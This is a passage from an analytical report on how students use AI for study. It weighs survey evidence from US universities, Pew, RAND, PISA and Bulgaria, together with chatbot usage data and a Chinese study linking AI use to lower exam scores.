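If 8% of students paste AI text and each student knows the habits of eight peers, 49% would know someone who does it. This would be enough to produce the gap between what students say of themselves and of their peers without anyone lying. But the number of peers whose habits a student knows should be roughly the same for every task. If it were eight, more than 99.9% of students would know someone who asks AI to explain concepts, and only 58% said that their peers do this. To match the survey answers, the number would have to be about one for explaining concepts and about three for drafting essays.

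So students can't simply have answered yes whenever they knew one person who used AI in a certain way. That explanation could still hold if shortcuts are more visible than other uses. Students are more likely to talk about a classmate who pastes in a whole essay the night before a deadline than one who asks a chatbot to explain inflation. Otherwise, some of the gap must come from students hiding their own use or exaggerating their peers' use.

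Students also have to guess at some of what their peers do. They may see a classmate copy an answer from a screen, but they can't see whether the classmate later worked to understand it. The researchers asked about peers first, which might also have affected the answers. Students may have found it easier to admit to something their peers seem to do, or they may have wanted to present themselves as the exception. Asking a random half of the next sample about themselves first would show which effect, if either, is stronger.

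### The same gap at other universities

The University of Chicago study by Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 undergraduates about AI use in general. According to The Hechinger Report, 60% said they use AI, and 90% said the average student on campus does. Because the question was about the average student, it is less likely that the gap arose from respondents thinking of one well-known heavy user.

The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use* argues that respondents belong to the same population as their peers, so the two figures should match. This assumes that students judge their peers correctly on average. The researchers then asked 98 undergraduates what could explain the gap, and many mentioned shame or a fear of seeming incapable. That makes under-reporting plausible, but these students were mostly explaining why other people might lie. One instead argued that a small group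 of heavy users leads others to assume nearly everyone relies on AI.

At Michigan, 20% of students said they always or usually use AI, while 74% believed their peers use it that often. Similarly, 78% said they always or usually follow their courses' AI policies, but 80% thought other students follow them only sometimes or less often. The 1,611 responses came from courses whose instructors volunteered to share the survey, so the sample was not random, though the same students answered about themselves and their peers.

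The University of Michigan considers it equally possible that the gap arises because students under-report their own AI use or because they overestimate their peers' use, as they do with drinking. The Hechinger Report describes how some colleges stopped warning students about binge drinking and instead told them that most students drink in moderation. According to some public health officials, the number who said they drink heavily then fell. This evidence has the same weakness as the AI surveys, because a campaign that presents moderation as normal could also make heavy drinkers less willing to admit how much they drink.

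Dartmouth similarly suggests that colleges could relieve the pressure to keep up by telling students how little AI misuse their peers report. If the reported 8% is accurate, this would correct a harmful rumour, but if the true figure is 20%, it would falsely reassure the students who do their own work. Colleges should find out the true figure first, for example with a list experiment like the one in Vietnam.

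Igor Chirikov's team analysed responses from more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities, in a survey that used an indirect method to make honest answers easier. At least 9% of those who used AI had used it to cheat. The rate was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Chirikov calls these numbers conservative because the method misses uses that students don't realise are forbidden. He also told Maya Kapoor of UC Berkeley that the survey already feels as if it came "from a past life". It dates from spring 2024, when only about two-thirds of the students used AI.

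The wording of the questions may explain as much of the gap as shame does. At American University's Kogod School of Business in Washington, Eid, Martinez and colleagues (2026) asked students anonymously whether they had ever used AI as a shortcut or substitute for their own work, and 43.5% said yes. That is close to the 50% of students nationally who say their peers paste AI text, but the Kogod question is much broader, since one shortcut in three years of study is enough for a yes. Many students may take an occasional shortcut and remember their classmates' lapses, but not regard their own as something they "do". Of the Kogod students who said yes, 79.5% blamed lack of time and 56.8% said the work had seemed like busywork.

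### Writing, fairness and jobs

According to the abstract of Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon's paper, 92% of students agree that AI is harmful to writing. That figure is for Dartmouth undergraduates, and the national figure is 84%. According to Dartmouth's summary, the statement was that using AI for writing *can* hurt the development of writing skills, so a student could agree and still think her own use does no harm.

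Nationally, 52% also say that working back and forth with AI produces something better than they or the AI would produce alone. These opinions are compatible, because a student can hand in a better essay but learn less from writing it. A grade for the essay would reward only its quality.

Both nationally and at Dartmouth, 70% of students say AI has made take-home work unfair. Nationally, 39% feel they have to use AI because their peers do, compared with 14% of Dartmouth's incoming students, who were asked about high school. The difference may be because competition is stronger at college, or because graded work outside class counts for more there. The next survey could show whether the incoming students feel more pressure after a year at Dartmouth.

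This sense of unfairness depends partly on what students believe about each other. If they overestimate cheating, they will also overestimate how unfair take-home work is. But the work is still unfair even if 8% is correct. In a class of 100, eight students would hand in AI text with little editing, and teachers may well give some of them better marks than students who wrote their own.

At Dartmouth, 84% of students say that AI is changing jobs in their field but not necessarily eliminating them. Graduates of a famous college have better prospects than most, so this figure shouldn't be generalized to all American students. Dartmouth students are more likely than students nationally to think strong AI skills will matter for their careers (74% against 55%). The college is now interviewing employers to see whether they agree.

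The Kogod survey gives some evidence that employers care about these skills. The share of its students whom potential employers had asked about AI rose from 11.6% in 2024 to 42.6% in 2026. Axios' *College AI use spikes* (2026) described this as the share of job interviews that included questions about AI. That share would be lower if some students had several interviews and were asked about AI in only one.

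### Subject of study and the wish for teaching

At Dartmouth, differences between fields were twice as large as differences between class years across 24 opinion questions. Among science students, 70% say AI deepens their understanding and 57% say it makes them more confident in their reasoning, compared with 48% and 40% of students in the arts and humanities.

About 9% of the Dartmouth sample, or roughly 110 students, study the humanities. If they were a random sample, the margin of error on the 22-point gap in understanding would be about 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The national sample is much less useful here because only 4% of its students, about 40 people, are in the arts and humanities. A result of 50% among them would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

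A plausible reason for the difference is that science students can often test an AI explanation by solving the next problem, while in a history or literature course, writing is a large part of what students are supposed to learn. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon conclude that rules on AI should vary by discipline, and Chirikov draws the same conclusion from his own data.

Students mostly learn to use AI without help. Nationally, 79% say they developed their skills largely on their own, as do 86% at Dartmouth. Of Dartmouth's incoming students, 23% said that no class at their high school permitted AI. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon found strong demand for more teaching, within courses and in separate workshops. At Michigan, 85% of students want the university to provide moderate to extensive preparation, and 70% think it provides little or none. The Michigan survey was done to prepare for a seminar on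 teaching with AI, and instructors interested in the subject may have been more likely to share it, but with figures this high, a better sample would probably still show a majority.

### How many American students use AI

In July 2026, The College Fix gave American readers the worldwide figure of nearly 90%. Within four weeks, on 4 August, Broderick (2026) reported that nearly a third of college students use AI "as part of daily life".

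The August figure comes from the Kogod survey of business students at one university. The story, which the local station TMJ4 also carried, names the school that did the study but doesn't mention that the respondents were its own students. Axios reported that they were, and warned that the results may not apply to other colleges.

Eid and colleagues asked how many times a week students use AI for school, internships or employment. In 2026, 29.0% answered 11 or more, up from 6.2% in 2024. Those uses could all fall on one day, so the answer doesn't establish daily use. The published total of 483 respondents covers all three years. The percentages for 2026 fit a sample of 207, so the headline about college students is based on about 60 students who gave that answer.

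Most of the increase had happened by 2025, when the share was 24.8%. The further rise of about four points could easily be due to chance. The survey also moved from a Google form to a different survey service after 2024, though in all three years professors posted a link so that students could answer in class.

Other figures from the same survey are much higher. Only 4.3% of the students said they use AI zero times a week for study or work, so nearly 96% use it at least weekly. The report's summary says "more than 80%" had used AI for academic work in the past six months, but this seems too low, since 86.0% had used one tool, the search tool Perplexity. The school gives all its students the paid version of Perplexity, so they are a poor guide to students elsewhere.

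Gallup's survey with the Lumina Foundation, which funds work on access to higher education, is a better source on daily use. It sampled nearly 3,800 students, according to The EDU Ledger's *Lumina Foundation-Gallup Survey Examines AI Use Among College Students*. In October 2025, 57% of the students used AI in their coursework at least weekly, and about one in five used it daily. More men than women used it daily (27% against 17%), and students in business, technology and engineering used it most often.

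The Dartmouth survey's national sample is harder to compare with the Digital Education Council's 65% for the US and Canada, because the table above gives figures only for separate tasks. Since 61% of students use AI to explain concepts, at least that many use it for something. The total would be 65% if one in ten of the other students used it for another task, and about 80% if half of them did. It is probably closer to 80%, because students who don't need explanations may still want summaries or help with an essay.

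Gallup's result also suggests that the Council's 65% is too low for the United States. If both figures were right, 88% of those who use AI would have to use it every week, but in the Council's 2024 survey only 63% of users did. Axios reports that Inside Higher Ed surveyed 1,038 students at two-year and four-year colleges and found that 85% had used generative AI for coursework in the past 12 months. A range of 80% to 90% for any use within a year fits most of this evidence, though the Council may have surveyed campuses where AI is less popular.

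### What American faculty say

Watson and Rainie surveyed 1,057 faculty in October and November 2025 for their January 2026 report, on behalf of the American Association of Colleges and Universities and Elon University in North Carolina. They invited people the association already knew, and say the results can't be generalised to all faculty.

Of these faculty, 78% say cheating on their campus has increased since generative AI became widely available, and 73% have dealt with at least a few cases in their own courses. These answers support the view that students under-report misuse, but they don't show by how much. If only 2% of students misused AI, a lecturer who taught 100 students a year and caught them all would still see two cases a year.

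The same caution applies to a survey of more than 3,000 faculty by the College Board (2026), the organisation that runs the SAT admissions test. In that survey, 74% of faculty report that students use AI to write essays. In the Dartmouth survey's national sample, 23% of students say they use AI to draft essays. Both figures can be right, because a lecturer with only a few such students would still report this.

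Faculty also disagree about what counts as cheating:

| What the student does with AI | Legitimate | Cheating | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorms and refines project ideas | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| Improves their own work, for example by checking facts and citations | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Gets feedback on a draft, based on the grading criteria, and makes the suggested edits | 45% | 34% | 21% |
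| Writes the paper from a detailed AI outline | 29% | 52% | 18% |
| Has AI write the first draft, then edits it | 11% | 76% | 13% |

There is near-general agreement only on the last of these uses. Most faculty (87%) have written AI rules for their own students, but only 35% say their department has any. A student taking four courses may therefore have to follow four sets of rules, and an outline that one lecturer recommends could be an offence in another's course. At Michigan, 61% of students had taken a course that banned all use of AI, and 18% had taken one that allowed it for every purpose. Some students may break a rule without knowing it, and would honestly tell a surveyor that they had not cheated.

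Among faculty, 95% expect students to become too reliant on AI and 90% expect weaker critical thinking, though 61% think AI will help adapt learning to individual students. Faculty also worry more about jobs than Dartmouth's students do, with 49% expecting AI to do their students' careers more harm than good over the next five years. Among those who teach arts and humanities, 66% expect this.

Some of this pessimism comes from people with little experience of the software, since 26% of the faculty, and 40% of those in the arts and humanities, never use generative AI. But inexperience can't explain why 95% of the faculty expect students to rely on AI too much. Even if every non-user expected this, about 93% of the users must have expected it too.

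Like students, faculty think better of themselves than of their peers. While 66% consider themselves very or somewhat effective at recognising AI-generated work, only 46% say this of their colleagues.

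## School pupils in random-sample surveys

American school pupils seem to use AI for study less than American undergraduates do. In autumn 2025, 54% of teenagers told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork. That December, 62% of pupils and college students told RAND, a policy research institute, that they used AI for homework. Both surveys used panels meant to represent the whole country, and both figures are far below the 95% from Bulgaria, where schools volunteered to take part.

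Surveys that use random samples can also find high rates of AI use. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, draws random samples of 15-year-olds for its PISA tests, and on average 86% of those in its member countries use AI chatbots for schoolwork.

### How Pew reached American teenagers

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) is based on a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, and one parent of each, conducted between 25 September and 9 October 2025. The polling company Ipsos found the families through its KnowledgePanel, whose members it now recruits by drawing home addresses at random. Ipsos gives internet access to members who have none, so the panel includes families that an ordinary online poll would miss.

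Ipsos invited a random selection of 3,516 panel members who had said they had a teenager. Of these, 2,067 replied and qualified, but 449 parents did not agree to let Ipsos contact the teenager, and 157 teenagers never started or did not finish. Many more people had dropped out earlier. About 8% of those Ipsos had originally approached joined the panel, 33% of those were still active, and 45% of the members invited to this survey completed it. The overall response rate is therefore

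0.08 × 0.33 × 0.45 = 0.012

or 1.2%. Pew's figures could therefore still be wrong if families who join panels differ from those who don't. The advantage over an open sample is that Pew knows how many people dropped out at each step. It also weighted the answers by age, sex, ethnic group, household income and region, among other things.

Pew gives a margin of error of 3.3 points for its sample of 1,458 teenagers. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.6 points, but Pew invited extra Black and Hispanic families and then gave each of their answers less weight, which loses some precision. The survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 880 teenagers.

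### What the 54% covers

Pew asked teenagers whether they had heard of AI chatbots "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai", and then whether they ever use one. Only those who said yes to both saw the question "Have you ever used artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?", which included help with schoolwork. Of all teenagers, 64% said they use chatbots, and 85% of these had used one for schoolwork, which is 54% of all teenagers.

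The order of the questions probably lowers the result. A pupil who tried ChatGPT for one essay in 2023 and then stopped using it could truthfully say that she doesn't use chatbots, and so would not have been asked about schoolwork.

McClain and colleagues also asked how much of their schoolwork teenagers do with a chatbot's help:

| Amount of schoolwork | Share of all teenagers |
|---|---|
| All or almost all | 3% |
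| Most | 7% |
| Some | 21% |
| A little | 23% |
| None | 45% |

31% of teenagers use a chatbot for more than a little of their schoolwork. About three in ten use chatbots daily, but that includes use for any purpose, such as fun or advice. For school, 48% have used one to research a topic, 43% to solve a maths problem and 35% to edit their own writing. These figures don't separate marked work from other work.

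### Income and ethnic group

Boys and girls use chatbots at similar rates. The differences between ethnic groups and between income groups are larger, especially among the heaviest users.

| Teenagers | Have used a chatbot for schoolwork | Do all or most schoolwork with one |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 60% | 18% |
| Hispanic | 62% | 16% |
| White | 49% | 6% |
| Household income under $30,000 | not published | 20% |
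| $30,000 to $74,999 | not published | 15% |
| $75,000 or more | not published | 7% |

Only 300 teenagers were in the lowest income group, so chance could explain the difference between 20% and 15%. The difference between 20% and 7% is about twice its margin of error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Pew does not publish results by ethnicity within each income group, so part of the gap between Black and White teenagers may be due to income. Poorer pupils may also use chatbots in place of the help that better-off pupils get from tutors or parents, but Pew did not ask about that.

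Parents' answers suggest a different pattern. In the highest income group, 54% of parents said their teenager uses chatbots, compared with 42% in each of the other two income groups. But parents are not a reliable guide. Overall, 51% said their teenager uses chatbots and 28% weren't sure, while 64% of the teenagers said they use them.

### Growth between rounds

The share of American teenagers who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork rose from 13% in 2023 to 26% in 2024, according to a New York Times article, *More Than Half of Teens Use Chatbots for Schoolwork* (2026). Pew's figure for 2025 is 54%, but the question now covers all chatbots, so use may not have doubled again. The new wording is unlikely to explain the whole rise, since that would require 28% of teenagers to use only other chatbots for schoolwork, more than had used ChatGPT the year before.

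RAND's 2025 figures are better evidence of growth over a short period. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports answers from the American Youth Panel, which includes middle-school pupils from about age 11, high-school pupils and college students. The share using AI for homework rose from 48% in May to 62% in December, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026). Most of the increase was among middle- and high-school pupils.

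The news site MeriTalk SLG reports that the December round had 1,214 respondents. If the May round was about as large, the margin of error on the change would be about 4 points before accounting for weighting, so the 14-point rise is very probably real.

RAND's and Pew's results are closer than the headline figures make them look. RAND's increase averages about two percentage points a month, which would put use at about 58% in early October, when Pew found 54%. The four-point difference could be due to chance or to the college students in RAND's sample. Older students use AI more, according to *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026), a University of Virginia article on the RAND results.

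Two other surveys, which Education Week (2026) describes as nationally representative, also found that most American teenagers use AI for schoolwork. The research organisation NORC questioned 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media in April and May 2026. Britebound, a non-profit that helps pupils plan what to do after leaving school, surveyed 3,000 secondary pupils aged 13 to 18 online in October and November 2025.

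### PISA: one question in many countries

The OECD has published pupils' answers about AI use from PISA 2025, the latest round of its test of 15-year-olds. Schleicher (2026) reports in *PISA 2025* that more than 760,000 pupils from 91 countries and economies took part. PISA's organisers normally draw schools at random and then pupils within them. After a two-hour test, the pupils fill in a questionnaire that takes about 35 minutes.

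The questionnaire asked how often pupils use AI chatbots for four kinds of schoolwork. The OECD's country note on Costa Rica gives the averages for its member countries alongside the Costa Rican results:

| Use of AI chatbots for schoolwork | OECD average | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|
| At least weekly, to help them learn | 46% | 50% |
| At least weekly, for first research on a new topic | 31% | 40% |
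| At least weekly, to summarise a text they had to read | 30% | 37% |
| At least weekly, to draft text for written assignments | 29% | 34% |
| Never or almost never, for any of the four | 14% | 10% |

The 86% who use AI are all the pupils outside the table's last row. That row includes pupils who "almost never" use AI, so the share who have tried it at least once must be somewhat higher than 86%. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* found that only about one pupil in five uses AI almost daily.

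The share of non-users ranges from 4% in Vietnam to almost 40% in Japan, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). So a random sample can produce a figure as high as Bulgaria's or Jamaica's. Jamaica did not take part in PISA 2025. Bulgaria did, but the text of the OECD's chapter does not discuss its share of non-users. Most countries' shares appear only in a chart and a data table.

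The OECD suggests that government policy may explain some of the differences among high-scoring countries. Korea and Singapore have extensive policies on digital learning, while Japan and Estonia, where pupils use AI less often, have narrower ones. Taiwan is an exception, because its pupils use AI relatively little even though it has had a large digital-learning policy since 2021.

The OECD found that pupils who don't use AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer families, and frequent users from better-off ones. Pew found that low-income American teenagers are the most likely to do most of their schoolwork with a chatbot. These findings can both be true, because the OECD measured how often pupils use AI and Pew measured how much of their work they do with it. A pupil who asks a chatbot one question every evening is a frequent user, while a pupil who rarely does homework could use a chatbot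 for all of it and still not be one. Lack of devices or a good internet connection may also keep more poor pupils from using AI in some countries than in the United States.

The OECD warns that cultural norms, missing answers and different readings of a question can all affect comparisons between countries. Schleicher advises particular caution with the American questionnaire results, so PISA can't show whether Pew's 54% is too low.

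### How common pupils think cheating is

Among American teenagers, 34% said students at their school use chatbots to cheat extremely or very often, 25% said somewhat often, 14% said rarely or never, and 15% were not sure. Most of the rest were not asked, because they were home-schooled or had not heard of chatbots. Of those who were asked, 67% said students cheat with chatbots at least somewhat often.

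As with the American undergraduates, many pupils may know about the same few offenders, so this doesn't mean that most pupils cheat. Pupils who have used chatbots for schoolwork are more likely to think cheating is common, and 76% of them say it happens at least somewhat often. They may notice more of it, or find it easier to justify their own use if they think others do worse.

McClain and colleagues let pupils decide what counts as cheating, so one pupil might include any chatbot help with homework, and another only essays written entirely by a chatbot. Parents were also divided, with 58% saying they would be comfortable with their teenager using a chatbot for help with schoolwork, 23% saying they would not, and 15% unsure.

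### Worry about thinking

In RAND's December survey, 67% of pupils and students said that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking, up from 54% in February. Among high-school pupils, the share rose from 55% to 65%, and 70% of college students agreed in December (Education Week, March 2026).

Non-users worry the most. The California School Boards Association, in CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*, puts their share at 78%. If 62% of respondents use AI and the overall figure is 67%, about 60% of users must also believe that it does harm:

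(67 − 0.38 × 78) / 0.62 ≈ 60

Many pupils therefore keep using AI even though they think it harms students' thinking. They may think that their own use is careful, or that finishing an assignment tonight matters more than a skill they might lose later. Heather Schwartz, who co-wrote the report, told Education Week that pupils' belief in the harm doesn't prove it exists, though a handful of studies suggest that AI acts as a crutch.

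The worry appears much less common when pupils have to raise it themselves. Pew asked the 26% of teenagers who expect AI to have a negative effect on society for their main reason, and 34% of them, or about 9% of all teenagers, mentioned over-reliance or a loss of critical thinking or creativity. It is much easier to agree with a statement than to think of it, but the two questions also differ in other ways, such as Pew's focus on society over the next 20 years.

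### Rules and guidance

Pew's report does not include a question about school rules. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) says that teenagers rarely receive safety guidelines and that training in AI literacy is lagging. Common Sense Media campaigns for healthy technology use among young people, so it has a reason to emphasise this. But RAND's report also led to calls for clearer school rules, and in Bulgaria only a quarter of pupils knew of any rules at their school.

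PISA measured teaching about AI but not rules on it. On average, about six in ten pupils in OECD countries said their lessons had included judging the quality of AI-generated information. Of these, 46% did so only sometimes, so about a third of all pupils did it often or very often. The share who did it at all ranged from 31% to more than 80% across countries. The OECD found that disadvantaged pupils were less likely to get this practice, which could leave them less prepared to spot a chatbot's mistakes.

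### Why Bulgaria's figure is 41 points higher than Pew's

| Survey | Who answered | When | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Африканов и Ленкова (BASSCOM) | Bulgarian pupils at schools that volunteered | Dec 2025 to Feb 2026 | Any answer except "never" when asked how often they use AI for study | 94.7% |
| OECD (PISA) | 15-year-olds, average of member countries | 2025 | More than "never or almost never" for at least one of four tasks | 86% |
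| Schwartz and Diliberti (RAND) | American pupils and college students | Dec 2025 | Using AI for homework | 62% |
| McClain and colleagues (Pew) | Americans aged 13 to 17 | Sept to Oct 2025 | Using chatbots, and having used one for help with schoolwork | 54% |

The difference in survey dates probably explains a small part of the gap. The midpoint of BASSCOM's survey period was about three and a half months after Pew's survey. At RAND's rate of two percentage points a month, American use would have risen by about 7 points in that time.

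**Age** probably explains very little, since most of BASSCOM's pupils were also teenagers under 18.

Wording could explain much more. BASSCOM asked about AI in general, which pupils could take to include the AI functions in Canva, while Pew asked about chatbots and put the schoolwork question only to current users. The threshold alone can also change a result substantially. In PISA, 86% of 15-year-olds reported using AI at all, 46% reported using it weekly to help them learn, and about 20% reported using it almost daily.

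The country surveyed could matter just as much. When the OECD asked pupils around the world the same question, the share who use AI differed by about 36 percentage points between Japan and Vietnam. That is almost as large as the gap between the Pew and BASSCOM surveys, but these figures don't establish that Bulgarian pupils use AI more than American ones.

The remaining factor is **sampling**, whose effect is the hardest to isolate. Frequent use among BASSCOM's pupils is close to the OECD average, which suggests that its volunteer schools did not attract an unusual number of enthusiasts. In its survey, 47.6% use AI several times a week or more and 18.4% use it daily, compared with the OECD's 46% and one in five. The difference is mainly among pupils who seldom use AI. If fewer than one in five of the Bulgarian pupils who answered "sometimes" had chosen "never or almost never" on the PISA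 questionnaire, BASSCOM's total would also have fallen to 86%.

But Bulgaria may not be typical. Eurostat found that 50% of Bulgarians aged 16 to 24 used generative AI in 2025, compared with 63.8% across the EU, according to BTA's *Half of 16-to-24-Year-Olds in Bulgaria Use Generative AI Tools*. BTA writes that Bulgaria ranks fourth, but its figures for other countries show that this means fourth from the bottom.

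The Eurostat figure covers use for any purpose, so it is stronger evidence against the 95% than the same figure for study alone would be. Suppose again that 70% of the age group are still studying. Even if every user were a student, only 50/70, or 71%, of students would have used generative AI in Eurostat's three-month period. A more realistic estimate for study is lower. Across the EU, 39.3% of young people used it for formal education, or about 62% of young users. At the same ratio, 31% of young Bulgarians would have used it for education, which is 44% of students.

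That estimate is hard to reconcile with BASSCOM's finding that 47.6% of pupils use AI several times a week, because the share who use it that often can't exceed the share who have used it in the past three months. Growth in use during 2025 and the calculation's assumptions could each explain part of the difference. General use also doesn't reliably indicate use for schoolwork. In Estonia, 82.8% of young people use generative AI, the second-highest share in the EU, yet the OECD names Estonia as a country where pupils use it less often for school. Even so, Eurostat's figure is a good reason to suspect that BASSCOM's volunteer schools had more AI users than other Bulgarian schools.

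The best check on BASSCOM's 95% would be Bulgaria's own PISA result. The organisers planned to test about 9,600 Bulgarian ninth-graders at 211 schools between 24 March and 9 May 2025, according to Bulgarian National Radio's *Students will now be able to test their PISA skills online* (2025). That is almost as many pupils as BASSCOM surveyed, from more than three times as many schools. BASSCOM's survey came about nine months later, by which time use could have risen by as much as 18 points at RAND's rate. A PISA figure of 80% would be compatible with BASSCOM's 95%, but 65% would be strong evidence that the volunteer schools were unusual.

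## What chat records and exam results add

Nearly all the figures so far depend on what people told surveyors. AI companies have records of students' conversations, and schools have records of marks and sometimes of time spent on homework. These records are poor evidence of how many students use AI, but better evidence of what they use it for and how much they learn.

### Student conversations with Claude

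In April 2025, Anthropic published its first report on how university students use its Claude chatbot. Tulane University's *How Students Actually Use AI, When No One Is Watching* says the company started with about a million conversations and kept those about academic work. The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds* reports that this left 574,740 conversations from an 18-day period.

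A system called Clio sorted the conversations. Claude first extracts features of each one, such as its topic and number of turns. Clio then groups similar conversations, describes each group without private details, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy for Anthropic's analysts to explore. Anthropic says Claude does all of this sorting without human analysts. This protects students' privacy but makes it hard for outsiders to check how often Claude sorts a conversation wrongly.

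Anthropic sorted students' conversations with Claude by whether the student asked directly for a quick result or worked through the task with it, and by whether the student wanted to solve a problem or produce something, such as an essay. Each of the four combinations made up 23% to 29% of conversations, and 47% were direct requests for a result.

The 47% does not measure cheating, because a student checking the answer to a practice problem they have solved counts as making a direct request, while one who spends an hour polishing a take-home exam with Claude, against the rules, counts as collaborating. It is also a share of conversations, not of students, so heavy users count for more, as they do in StarApple's figure for homework help in Jamaica.

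Some of the users may not have been students. Downes, in *Anthropic Education Report*, describes the users as early adopters and suspects that the sample included a fair number of teachers, because some of the collaborative conversations looked like preparation for teaching. In a separate report, Anthropic later analysed about 74,000 conversations from May and June 2025 by higher-education professionals.

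Anthropic has since let independent researchers use its usage data to study their own questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* reports that in nearly three-quarters of conversations people set the direction while Claude assisted, and that they usually adapted its output. Those results aren't specific to students. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, Anthropic kept the raw data, ran the analyses on its own computers and reviewed every output before releasing it.

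### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

OpenAI's study covers people of all occupations. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that a language model classified nearly a million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. The HBS AI Institute quotes the researchers as saying that none of them saw users' messages.

Requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of messages, according to a blog post by one of the study's co-authors. The number of these requests varies with the school year, which suggests that many come from students. But the 10.2% figure understates the share of messages about study, because a request to write an essay would probably count as writing rather than tutoring. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites OpenAI's research as showing that more than a quarter of college-age users' messages relate to learning.

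About two-thirds of all writing requests ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change the user's own text, according to a passage that National Review quotes from the study. This figure also includes office workers who want an email corrected, so it doesn't show that few students ask for finished work.

The study leaves out users under 18, people who were not logged in, and business and education accounts, as United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* points out. So it can't be used to check the Bulgarian or Jamaican figures for school pupils, and it misses university students who use accounts provided by their university.

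Neither company can tell from a conversation what the student handed in, whether it counted towards a grade or whether the teacher allowed AI. Both also sell chatbots to universities, and Anthropic cites findings from its student report in *Navigating AI in education together*, a page promoting Claude to them. Still, a company that only wanted to advertise a learning tool would probably not have reported that nearly half of the conversations were direct requests for a result.

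### What students typed and what they reported

Contractor and Reyes could compare students' ChatGPT conversations with their survey answers. At Middlebury College in Vermont, they let 107 students use ChatGPT while studying an unfamiliar topic and writing an essay about it. A week later, they asked the students what they had used it for.

| Use of ChatGPT | According to the chat records | According to the students |
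|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 56% | 46% |
| Drafting text | 29% | 17% |
| Editing text | 23% | 14% |

Students under-reported using AI to draft text by much more than they under-reported AI use in general. Being allowed to use AI raised recorded use by 66 percentage points and self-reported use by 61. This supports the view that surveys measure fairly well whether students use AI at all, but miss a lot of AI-written text.

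Shame probably mattered less here than in ordinary coursework, since the students had permission. Some may have forgotten a request after a week, and the language model that classified the records may have counted as drafting what a student thought of as a small correction. If students in the Dartmouth survey's national sample under-reported drafting to the same degree, the true share who draft essays with AI would be about 39% instead of 23%:

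23 × 29 / 17 ≈ 39

That is still well below the 54% who said their peers do it, so under-reporting on this scale would explain only about half the gap.

### Time spent on mathematics

Researchers can also detect AI use from records of study time, without asking students. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used data from an online mathematics platform to track how long students spent learning to solve problems that AI can easily solve. After ChatGPT's release, college students' time on these problems fell by 2.8% per quarter, or 26.9% over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% among high-school pupils and 9.0% among middle-school pupils, with no detectable change in grade 5.

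Among college students, the change disappeared entirely under supervision, so many were probably getting answers from AI when nobody was watching. If they had simply become more efficient, perhaps because AI had explained the methods well, they should also have been faster when supervised. Four of the five researchers work for the education company McGraw Hill. Although their data can't identify which students used AI, the data don't depend on anyone admitting it.

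### Better homework, worse exams

On 18 August 2026, The Economist reported that pupils in China who used AI improved their homework scores but did much worse in exams. Slashdot's *AI Boosted Homework Scores, Then Exam Scores Dropped* (2026) reproduced part of the article, and the Bulgarian news agency Cross.bg reported the findings on 21 August. Cross.bg also attributed a 94% figure for British students to a survey by the education company Chegg, whereas The Economist had attributed it to "more recent polls". The figure matches HEPI's for use in assessed work.

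These reports are based on *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which covers 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China, about 90% of those enrolled there. In June 2025, teachers sent them a survey that asked when they had started using generative AI, and over 96% gave valid answers. About 80% had started by then. The local education bureau supplied up to three years of exam results and homework scores, along with the times when pupils opened and submitted each assignment.

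The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much each group of new users' scores changed after the month before they started, and subtracted the change over the same period among pupils who never used AI. For example, if users fall from 100 to 80 while non-users fall from 100 to 97 because the exam was harder, the estimated effect is

(80 − 100) − (97 − 100) = −17

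Six to ten months after pupils started using AI, the average effects were large:

- Homework scores were 18% higher.
- Homework took about 45 minutes per assignment instead of 64.
- Scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower.

These are percentages of the average score among pupils not using AI, so a pupil who would have scored 70 out of 100 might get 56. The fall in exam scores was 1.4 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. Averaging over seven to nine subjects narrows that spread, which makes the effect look larger when measured in SD. In mathematics alone, the fall was 22%, or 0.84 SD.

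Pupils who had used AI for at least two years scored 24% lower in the high-school entrance exam and 18% lower in the college entrance exam. The average fall across all users was only 7%, but many of them had started recently. These exams cover several years of material, so pupils who had started a few months earlier had learned most of it without AI.

### Does AI use cause the fall?

Strömberg and colleagues did not randomly assign pupils to use AI, so another cause is possible. A pupil who loses interest in school might both start using a chatbot and stop studying. The start dates are also a weakness, because pupils had to remember them or look up when they had registered.

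The researchers answer the most obvious objections well. Before pupils started using AI, their scores were almost the same as those of non-users and followed the same trend. A 20% fall within six months was extremely rare among pupils who weren't using AI, with only five cases. If a loss of interest often caused such falls, there should have been more of them before AI became common. The result was similar in county-wide exams, so changes teachers made to their own tests can't explain it.

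Exam scores also fell more among heavier users. The drop was 5% for pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week and 30% for those who used it for five hours or more. This is weaker evidence that AI caused the drop, since pupils who are falling behind may turn to AI more often.

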